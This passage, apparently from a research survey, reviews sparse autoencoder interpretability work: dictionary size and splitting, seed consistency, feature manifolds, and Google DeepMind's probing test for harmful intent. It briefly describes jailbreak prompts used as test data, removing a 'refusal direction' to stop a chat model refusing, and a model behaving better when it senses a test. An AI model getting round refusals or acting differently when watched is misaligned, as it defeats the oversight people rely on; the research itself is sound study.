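Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet. The single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. All three dictionaries describe the same activations, so the number of San Francisco latents depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

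Comparing dictionaries in this way needs no labelled examples, so researchers can compare all their latents, not only those for concepts on a list. But a comparison can show that two dictionaries disagree without showing which, if either, is right.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary could use its extra latents for concepts that a smaller one lacks or for finer versions of concepts it already has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separate the two cases with a method they call stitching. They add one latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplied missing information, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now contains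 it twice.

Suppose "San Francisco" contributes a vector of length 1 to the activation and the smaller dictionary reconstructs it perfectly. Adding a second San Francisco latent makes the reconstructed vector twice as long, so the squared error goes from 0 to 1. Leask and colleagues call such a latent a reconstruction latent. It improves the smaller dictionary only if it replaces the latents it overlaps with.

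Testing every combination would take too long, so they took each latent's highest cosine similarity with any decoder column in the smaller dictionary and called the latent novel if this was below a cut-off. They chose cut-offs of 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B by exploring the data. Since these values are far apart, the line between novel latents and the rest is only approximate.

The GPT-2 Small experiments used eight dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The smallest was turned into the one with 12,288 latents in four steps, doubling the size each time. In each step, adding the novel latents raised L0 and reduced the error. Swapping in the reconstruction latents then lowered L0 and, on average, reduced the error further. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some information, but larger ones also use some of their latents to represent the same information with fewer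 active at once.

Some of the reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes in three colours. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two to describe a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. This saves an active latent, as absorption does, even if colour and shape are independent. But "blue" no longer has its own latent, and a researcher looking for it would have to combine three latents, or ten if there were ten shapes.

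### Taking latents apart

To find out whether latents in large dictionaries are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of the first. It reconstructs each column from a few units of its own, called meta-latents. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, they used 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per column.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last of these, because a latent that absorbs "starts with E" has that direction in its decoder column. Other parts are harder to explain. For example, the latent for the Android operating system contained meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

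To test whether the parts made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it which of five latents had those parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, so one obvious part, such as sports, would often be enough to identify the right one. The meta-latents also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, which leaves much of each latent unaccounted for.

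A comparison with smaller dictionaries gives better evidence. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the larger dictionary still contains the general directions, but inside the decoder columns of more specific latents.

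Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units can't be divided further. They conclude that no single dictionary size provides such a set, because smaller dictionaries are incomplete and many latents in larger ones are combinations. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and doesn't rule out that canonical units exist and another method could find them. Training can also push a meta-SAE to combine concepts, as it can any sparse autoencoder, so the parts it finds may not be atomic either.

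### Dictionaries that differ only in their random start

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the model alone determined what a dictionary contains, changing the seed would only change the order of the latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160m. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but with different seeds. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger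 model.

The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on fragments of longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. But on average, latents that recurred across more seeds were easier to interpret.

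The number of known concepts found in a dictionary may therefore depend partly on the seed. A London borough without a latent in one dictionary might have one in another of the same size. Templeton and colleagues' count doesn't test this directly because it used only one dictionary of each size, and neither does this comparison, which had no list of concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so those dictionaries may agree more than dictionaries from independent runs would.

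#### The case that dictionaries can be consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this pessimism goes too far and that researchers should measure consistency routinely. Their score pairs the decoder columns $a_i$ and $a'_i$ of two dictionaries with $n$ latents each and averages the similarity of the pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\!\left(a_i,\ a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

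Here $\pi$ is the one-to-one pairing that gives the highest total. TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160m's residual stream reached 0.80. The researchers chose the settings for each design to maximize this score, so a typical dictionary would probably score lower.

A score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents recur. If 60% of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the score would be 0.80, but at most 60% would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the encoder rows to match. In one comparison of two TopK dictionaries, about 17% of the pairs had a cosine below 0.58. When a language model compared written descriptions of the two latents in each of these pairs, it usually rated them as quite different in meaning.

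The two studies also disagree about which designs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty than for TopK, while Song and colleagues found the highest scores for TopK and BatchTopK. The models, layers, tuning and scores all differed, so the disagreement is hard to settle from their results.

The two studies agree more closely on frequency, both finding that rare latents match less well across runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, the average cosine was 0.96 for the latents that fired most often and 0.51 for those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents tended to have no match in other runs, although some unmatched latents fired often. This makes it harder to find rare concepts, which are already the most likely to have no latent.

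Low consistency between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is wrong. One of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests had 80 true features and 160 latents. The dictionaries scored 0.95 for matching the true features but only 0.77 for matching each other. With so many spare latents, several could represent the same true feature, and different runs ended up with different selections.

High consistency doesn't prove that a dictionary is right either. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so the "starts with S" latent could fail to fire on the same tokens in two runs. The consistency score would not show this, because it compares only decoder columns, and absorption leaves the general latent's column correct.

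#### More data

Consistency also depends on how much data the autoencoder is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of latents in the paper's Gemma-2-2B dictionaries that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

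| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The smaller runs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, even when trained on only 5 million tokens. Their best single latents also predicted labelled concepts about as well as the reference's did. A dictionary can therefore do well on standard benchmarks even though few of its latents would persist through further training. Training on more data did not consistently reduce absorption.

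Some of the agreement in the table may come from the dictionaries having started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, the two latents have the same index, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights.

### When two latents count as the same

All these percentages depend on the rule for deciding that two latents are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three rules: the latents add the same direction, fire on the same inputs, or have the same effect on the model's output. They prove that the first two can disagree completely, because two latents can have identical decoder columns and never fire together, or always fire together and have columns at right angles.

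When a latent splits, whether its parts count as matches depends on the matching rule. Suppose a general latent in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in another, which share its direction and divide up its firings. If a narrower latent accounts for a share $s$ of the general latent's energy (its average squared value), the similarity between the two latents' firing patterns is $\sqrt{s}$. With eleven narrower latents of equal energy, each has a similarity of $\sqrt{1/11} \approx 0.30$, so none would pass a cut-off of 0.7, although together they reproduce the general latent exactly. Comparing directions instead would give each a similarity of 1, but one-to-one pairing would still leave ten of them unmatched.

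Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let a latent match several others at once. They distribute its energy across the latents of the other dictionary, favoring those that fire on the same inputs. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents from different runs both responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The second latent accounted for almost all of the first but also covered other things, a difference that a yes/no matching rule would miss.

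### Concepts that vary continuously

The split concepts discussed so far have natural parts, such as colours and shapes. Years, temperatures and times of day have no obvious dividing points, and a model may represent such a concept as a curve or surface instead of a single direction.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on points around a circle, a simple example of a manifold (a smooth shape). With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered its own arc, a pattern called tiling, and the loss kept falling as the arcs got shorter. The L1 penalty favours tiling for the same reason it favours absorption: one latent pointing straight at a point on the circle incurs a smaller penalty than two latents on either side of it, so adding that latent reduces the loss even though it creates no new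 concept.

Real dictionaries behave somewhat similarly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B formed smooth shapes for ages, temperatures, colours and weekdays. Gradually moving an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" also changed the model's predictions gradually, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

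The paper distinguishes three ways for a dictionary to represent such a shape:

- **Capture:** one small group of latents is active along the whole shape, and their values give the position, like coordinates on a map.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover separate stretches of it.
- **Dilution:** many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the shape.

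Synthetic dictionaries moved from shattering to capture to dilution as the researchers allowed more active latents. In Llama, they trained five designs at several sizes and L0 values and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a shape took many more latents than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Someone examining a last-digit latent might correctly describe it as "years ending in 7" without realizing that the model has a continuous representation of time.

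Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the disagreement between seeds. A circle can be divided into arcs starting from any point, so two runs could tile it differently and reconstruct it equally well. Ghosh and colleagues cite a result by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) that fits this account. In that work, the latents that varied with the seed clustered in small subspaces that recurred from run to run.

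Bhalla and colleagues also attribute many negative findings about sparse autoencoders to a mismatch between single directions and curved shapes. This is a reasonable explanation for weekdays or years, but not for all the known concepts that dictionaries have missed, since first letters and the names of people in a sentence don't form a continuum.

They reassemble split concepts without labels by grouping latents according to whether they tend to fire together or exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one fires. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one that nobody had specified in advance, for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder columns worked much less well. The researchers call their method a workaround and consider it unreliable, because latents that respond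 to several things blur the groups.

### How many latents one concept can use up

Tiling would be more serious if it took latents away from rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a budget in which $N$ latents have to be divided among all the concepts in the data. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

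where $L_i$ is the loss on that concept when it occurs. A concept that is just one direction needs a single latent, and further latents don't help. In that case, the best dictionary covers the $N$ most common concepts. For a curved concept, further latents may keep reducing the loss.

Suppose that frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on every concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

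$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would cover only about five times as many concepts.

They also simulated a case in which the most common concept was curved and all the others were single directions. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered 3 million concepts, and the remaining 97 million latents all represented the curved concept.

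A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The loss is lowest when one more latent would reduce it equally whether added to the curved concept or used for a new rare one. Adding a latent to the $n$ already on the curved concept reduces the loss by about $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while covering the $i$-th most common concept reduces it by $i^{-1.5}$, both in units of the most common concept's frequency. For $\beta = 0.05$ and $n$ = 97 million, both reductions are about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ when $i$ is about 2.9 million.

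The simulation shows what could happen under these assumptions, but Michaud and colleagues don't claim that it happens in real dictionaries. They acknowledge that absorption violates the model's assumptions that each latent serves only one concept and that concepts occupy separate spaces at right angles. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also uncertain.

When they trained autoencoders on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, where all points have the same strength, the loss fell with a $\beta$ of about 0.05, low enough to produce the pathological case. When strength varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They call this probably the strongest argument against the pathological case. They also searched Gemma Scope dictionaries for the closely packed latents that extreme tiling would produce, and found few.

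Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They sorted Gemma Scope latents by how often they fire, measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took these to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative. A negative $\alpha$ is outside the range their model covers, but if anything it is evidence against the pathological case.

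### Splitting that leaves a usable latent, and splitting that doesn't

Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to recognize and together cover the whole concept. Someone who finds one of several San Francisco latents can search for the others, and a researcher can combine the upper-case and lower-case latents for L. Nothing is lost if a general latent remains alongside the narrower ones and still fires on all of their examples.

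Splitting is harmful when no latent represents the general concept and no piece suggests what the others are. Combinations of colours and shapes would be a mild example, since the label "blue square" at least includes blue. The name-order latents in GPT-2 Small are a worse example, because the prompts that activated each one had only their name order in common. Tiled concepts probably fall between these. A weekday latent is easy to recognize, but a latent for one region of a less familiar continuum could look like a narrow, unrelated concept.

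Absorption can look like harmless splitting when researchers compare dictionaries, because in both cases one latent's firings are divided among several latents in the other dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues work out how the two differ in an idealized model. In a clean split, each of these latents receives a share of the general latent's energy and adds the same direction. In absorption, most of the energy may go to another general latent, while the absorbed share goes to a latent that also represents a more specific concept. This difference could help locate holes without labels, but the calculation considers only the latents involved, and in a full dictionary thousands of others could also receive some of the energy.

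An alternative is to look for the general concept in a smaller dictionary, and Leask and colleagues' results suggest that it will often be there. But smaller dictionaries are more prone to hedging, so a general latent found this way may include parts of other concepts that have no latent of their own.

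## Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders, wanted to know whether they helped with a concept that matters in practice, unlike first letters or chess pieces. It chose harmful intent, meaning that the user is asking a chat model for something harmful. Companies that run such models want to detect these requests cheaply, including disguised ones.

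Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the test in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a collection of informal research notes. Classifiers that used latents did worse than a linear probe, and the team announced in the same post that it would make sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

### The prediction

The researchers expected the linear probe to perform best on prompts like those in its training set, because it learns from labelled examples and can use the whole activation. But they thought a k-sparse probe on latents might do better out of distribution (OOD), on prompts from a different source.

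The researchers thought that a sparse probe, which can use only a few latents, might rely less on spurious correlations, which are patterns that match a label in one source of data but not in others. If every harmful prompt in a training set is an instruction and many of the harmless ones are questions, a probe can score well by detecting question marks, and testing it on more prompts from the same source won't reveal the mistake. A dense probe can use every dimension, so it has thousands of weights that can pick up faint cues like this. The researchers assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence. If the dictionary had clean latents for those concepts, a sparse probe should rely on those instead of spurious cues.

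A dictionary could therefore pass this test without a latent for harmful intent, as long as a handful of its latents together identified harmful intent. In that respect, the test was less strict than the borough count.

### The prompts

Smith and colleagues took harmful training prompts from HarmBench, a dataset for testing whether models refuse such requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. They then altered many of the prompts to make the task harder.

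| | Training and validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench, an over-refusal benchmark, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | four | two others |
| Harmless rewrites | count the words; ignore one item in a list | repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

AdvBench is another set of harmful requests. The over-refusal benchmark contains prompts that look toxic but aren't, so models often refuse them by mistake.

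A jailbreak is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Most jailbreaks in this test told the model to play a role, and one was a string of characters optimized to defeat refusals. The label stayed "harmful" even when the jailbreak worked, so the probe had to detect what the user wanted, not how the model would respond. When the researchers had weaker and stronger versions of a jailbreak, they put the weaker ones in the training set.

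The harmless rewrites kept the words of a harmful request but changed what the user wanted, for example to a count of the words in the request. A probe that only detected alarming vocabulary would wrongly classify these rewrites as harmful.

### The probes

The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a Google model with 9 billion parameters, because probing had worked most reliably there. A prompt has one activation per token, so the researchers had to reduce these to a single set of inputs. Taking each latent's highest value across the prompt was generally best, but using the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. The researchers suspect that the model gathers information about the whole request at that marker, which would explain why they gained less from taking the maximum than Anthropic had with a classifier for biology-related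 misuse.

The researchers chose latents for the k-sparse probes in two ways. They ranked latents by how much their average value differed between harmful and harmless training prompts. They also fit a regression with an L1 penalty, kept the latents with nonzero coefficients, and refit without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results.

They also trained ordinary linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. Such a probe shows how much of the concept a reconstruction preserves, though nobody would use one in practice.

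### The linear probe won

The linear probe on the original activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data. This surprised Smith and colleagues, because harmful intent had seemed like a complicated concept. They concluded that linear probes could already be useful for monitoring that uses little compute.

Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training set. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data considerably improved the best single latent, which sometimes came close to the linear probe out of distribution but never matched it.

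Probes with more latents fit the training set and did well on validation prompts. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that about 20 latents were needed, but in the detailed results they report that five or more closed most of the gap. Both can be true if closing the rest of the gap takes more latents. With either number, the k-sparse probes lost more accuracy on out-of-distribution prompts than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

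The table shows how much lower the probes on reconstructions scored than the probe on the original activations, presumably in AUROC.

| Dictionary | Training | Validation | OOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After fine-tuning on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With a loss of 0.048, the probe misranks about one OOD pair in twenty, compared with about one in a thousand for the original probe. The loss is about 27 times as large on OOD prompts as on validation prompts, so someone who tested only on validation prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction preserved almost everything.

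Smith and colleagues also say that fine-tuning closed about half the gap to dense probes. They must mean the sparse probes, because the loss in this table fell by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039.

A limit on the number of latents can't explain the loss on reconstructions, because every active latent contributes to each reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore interpret the loss as a sign that the dictionary discards information relevant to harmful intent.

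The reconstructions might instead contain enough information to classify the OOD prompts but lead the probe, during training, to rely on a cue that doesn't transfer, though this reading is less natural. Training a separate probe on reconstructions of OOD prompts would help distinguish the two readings, because a score close to 1 would mean the information is still there. The researchers don't report this control.

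### Whether the dictionaries had seen enough chat

One obvious possible cause is the text used to train the dictionaries. Google DeepMind had trained the original Gemma Scope dictionaries for its chat models on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without the models' replies. Harmful requests are rare in such text, and rare concepts often get no latent, as Templeton and colleagues found with chemical elements.

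A study from November 2024 supported this explanation. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, looked for the "refusal direction" in dictionaries for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. This direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the last token:

$$r = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmless})$$

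Arditi and colleagues had already shown that removing this direction from a chat model's activations largely stops the model from refusing, so the direction affects the model's behavior.

Kissane and colleagues trained two ReLU autoencoders on the same layer with the same settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens. One learned from the Pile, the large text collection mentioned earlier, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. They computed a second version of $r$ from each dictionary's reconstructions. The constant offset cancels, which leaves

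$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between latent $i$'s average values on harmful and harmless instructions, and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder column. The latents with the largest $\Delta_i$ contribute most to the dictionary's version of refusal.

The chat dictionary reproduced the direction $r$ more accurately and with far fewer latents. The researchers needed more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to approximate $r$ better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. The chat dictionary's most important latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The Pile dictionary's most important latent often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and its second most important fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

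Such a large difference would have been hard to predict from general measures of quality. On chat text, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance with an L0 of 57, and the Pile dictionary explained 75% with an L0 of 75.

The Pile dictionary had one latent that pointed roughly along the refusal direction. It fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent references to harm in general. Removing its decoder direction from the model prevented refusals less effectively than removing that of the best latent from the chat dictionary. On the 100 harmful instructions the researchers tried, removing the chat latent's direction worked slightly better than removing $r$ itself. They inspected some of the resulting answers to check that the model still worked, but did not measure side effects systematically.

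A rare concept may lack a latent because the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of it or because the model represents it faintly. The survey of elements and cities couldn't show which, but this experiment helps. Changing only the autoencoder's training text, while keeping the model the same, was enough to produce a good refusal latent. The text also mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat text reproduced the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

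The study covers one small model and one autoencoder per dataset, so differences between random seeds could account for part of the result. It also simplifies by treating a single direction as the correct answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although steering along any of them increases refusal in much the same way. A dictionary without a latent along $r$ might therefore have one for another kind of refusal, but that would not explain why removing the Pile dictionary's latent was less effective.

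#### Chat data helped less with harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tried the same remedy on Gemma. They trained new dictionaries entirely on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones. They also tried resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case latents that already represented other concepts could not learn new ones. Training on real conversations improved the probes in each case, and they found no consistent difference between the methods. They used the fine-tuned dictionaries for the main results because they were the quickest to produce.

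In another variant, Smith and colleagues added the prompts from the probing experiment to the fine-tuning data, sometimes repeating them several times. This should have helped if the main problem were a shortage of examples, but it made no significant difference either. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a few thousand short prompts may still be too small a share of the training text, and they suspect their measurements were too noisy to detect modest effects.

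The results may differ from those of the refusal study partly because the two studies looked at different concepts. Kissane and colleagues' latent fired before refusals, whereas the Gemma test counted a request as harmful even when a jailbreak prevented the refusal. A latent that tracks the model's tendency to refuse could work very well for changing refusals and still miss these jailbroken requests. Kissane and colleagues also did not test their latent as a classifier on new kinds of prompts, so the two results don't contradict each other.

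### Four explanations for the failure

Smith and colleagues give four possible explanations for the sparse probes' poor transfer and guess that a mixture of them is true.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe much. Suppose the linear probe's direction is an equal mixture of $n$ latent directions at right angles to each other. The best direction made from only $k$ of them then has a cosine similarity with it of

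$$\sqrt{k/n},$$

or 0.45 for 20 latents out of 100. Twenty might still suffice on the training set, where the same few signs of harm keep occurring together, and fail on prompts where harm takes other forms. Smith and colleagues also consider the possibility that harmful intent is vague and depends on the values of the people who label it. But a linear probe trained on one set of labels agreed almost perfectly with the labels of other datasets, which would be surprising if annotators meant very different things by harm.

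Another possibility is that the concept is simple but the latents for its parts are unclean. Absorption would produce much the same results as those observed. If a general latent for dangerous requests doesn't fire on requests about a particular topic, a sparse probe can compensate by including the latent for that topic. But it can learn to do this only for topics in its training set, so it would miss some new prompts on other topics where the general latent also fails to fire. This is speculative, since the team did not report searching for absorption among these latents.

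The dictionary may also lack some of the relevant directions, so the sparse probe would have to approximate them with the available latents. The loss on reconstructions is the most direct support for this explanation.

The last explanation is that dictionaries represent spurious cues as well as the true signal. If so, limiting the number of latents doesn't make a probe more likely to select the right ones. While preparing the data, the team had found that one of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca responded to question marks. It separated them because, in that early version of the test, only Alpaca contained questions. A sparse probe trained on that data would probably have selected this latent early, even though ignoring such cues was supposed to be the advantage of sparse probes.

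These explanations differ in whether better training would help. It might give a dictionary cleaner latents and fill in missing directions, but it would not make harmful intent simpler, and it might also produce a cleaner latent for question marks.

### Objections to the test

#### Sparse probing and decomposition

In a discussion of the results, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said it had wanted to test whether sparse autoencoders represent concepts crisply and decompose activations completely. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that sparse probing tests neither. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He argued that even if a dictionary broke every activation into understandable latents with nothing missing, a probe that used only a few of them might not generalize much better than a dense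 one.

He would accept a version in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use, as he and his colleagues had done in earlier work. In that version, the dictionary helps because people can understand its latents, which is a property that an automatic sparse probe never uses.

Smith and colleagues concede part of this, writing that in hindsight they are much less sure whether even an optimal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data. In the exchange with Marks, Nanda defended the test on other grounds. He would have been satisfied if the sparse probes had come close to the linear probe, but he thought a large gap implied that the dictionary had not found the right concepts. This might be because harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or because the autoencoders were poor. Either way, he counted the gap against a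 tool whose justification is practical usefulness.

The gap was large for probes that used a single latent from the original dictionaries, but the researchers describe it as generally small for probes that used five or more latents. Nanda's argument is therefore strongest when applied to the claim that one latent should capture one concept.

Marks's objection applies less well to the probes on reconstructions. These probes could use every latent, and if the decomposition were complete, the reconstruction would equal the activation and the loss would be zero. The out-of-distribution loss of 0.048 shows that the dictionary changes something that matters for detecting harmful intent, but it doesn't show whether the remaining latents are crisp.

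#### The model's concept and the labellers' concept

A commenter on the post argued that the test was unfair because it started from a human concept. The model may represent harmful intent in a way that mostly, but not always, agrees with the labels. A dictionary could capture that representation perfectly and still do worse than a probe trained directly on the labels. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

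The refusal study is some evidence for the reader's suggestion, since its target was a direction the model acts on and a dictionary trained on suitable text did well. The near-perfect linear probe is evidence against it, because it shows that the activations contain a direction that matches the labellers' concept across several datasets, whether or not the model uses it as a unit. This direction is the one that matters to a company that wants to detect harmful requests. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that the result weighs against sparse autoencoders as a practical tool, whatever its cause.

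#### Help from the latents in cleaning the data

The linear probe also benefited from the sparse autoencoder. The researchers found the question-mark problem by inspecting the autoencoder's latents, and they removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same cues and generalized less well.

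Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this somewhat biases the comparison against sparse autoencoders. But they doubt that they needed latents to find the problems, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts on which a linear probe scored highest. Smith and colleagues did not try this on their own data, and they aren't sure they would have noticed the question marks if they had used only linear probes.

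### The change of priorities

The team decided to pause fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. It planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how training changes a model's internals.

Smith and colleagues call the harmful-intent result disheartening but say it would not have been a sufficient reason by itself. They also cite other groups' negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering model behaviour, as well as problems such as absorption and poor sensitivity. They argue that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks on which they beat simpler methods. Nanda told Marks that team members disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent result deserved.

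The team suspected that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, but did not claim that they are useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It expected them to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and finding flaws in datasets. It also said that fundamental flaws are very hard to tell from fixable ones. For those who continued, it recommended studying the limitations directly instead of pursuing lower reconstruction error at a given L0.

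The Google DeepMind team kept to this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy post from December 2025, where it judged its prediction about OOD generalization mostly false. It noted a partial exception: another group's classifiers for personal information seemed to work better with latents, though not on English-only data. The team generally advised using sparse autoencoders for discovery and building a labelled dataset once there is a definite concept to study. It also regretted spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, from which it had learned little about what the dictionaries were good for.

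In a more recent example from the same post, Anthropic's researchers wanted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, because it made the model seem better behaved than it was. According to Google DeepMind, a simple direction computed from a contrasting pair of prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used this case to argue that interpretability researchers should choose objective tasks connected to a safety goal and check their methods on them.

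Google DeepMind nevertheless continued to train sparse autoencoders for others to use. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, also from December 2025, introduced them for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team repeated that fundamental research on these tools was no longer a priority and said it hoped the community would find them useful.

The new release includes the remedy that had partly worked for harmful intent. Each dictionary for a base model has a counterpart for the chat model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned these counterparts on the chat models' own replies to real user prompts. They also trained the dictionaries with a version of the Matryoshka method, which helps the dictionaries detect more useful concepts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* web page.

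McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction error, how often latents fire and how well a language model can explain them. They did not test whether the new dictionaries recover harmful intent or other known concepts, so it is unclear whether these dictionaries would do better on the test that contributed to the team's change of direction. The problems they hope others will work on include measuring how much sparse autoencoders miss and how much this matters in practice.

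## Wider comparisons with probes, prompts and random dictionaries

Google DeepMind tested one concept, harmful intent, on one layer of one chat model, so its result could have been a special case. Kantamneni and colleagues, including two members of the DeepMind team, compared latents with ordinary probes on 113 labelled tasks. They used Gemma-2-9B, the base version of that chat model, and repeated their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

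### 113 labelled tasks

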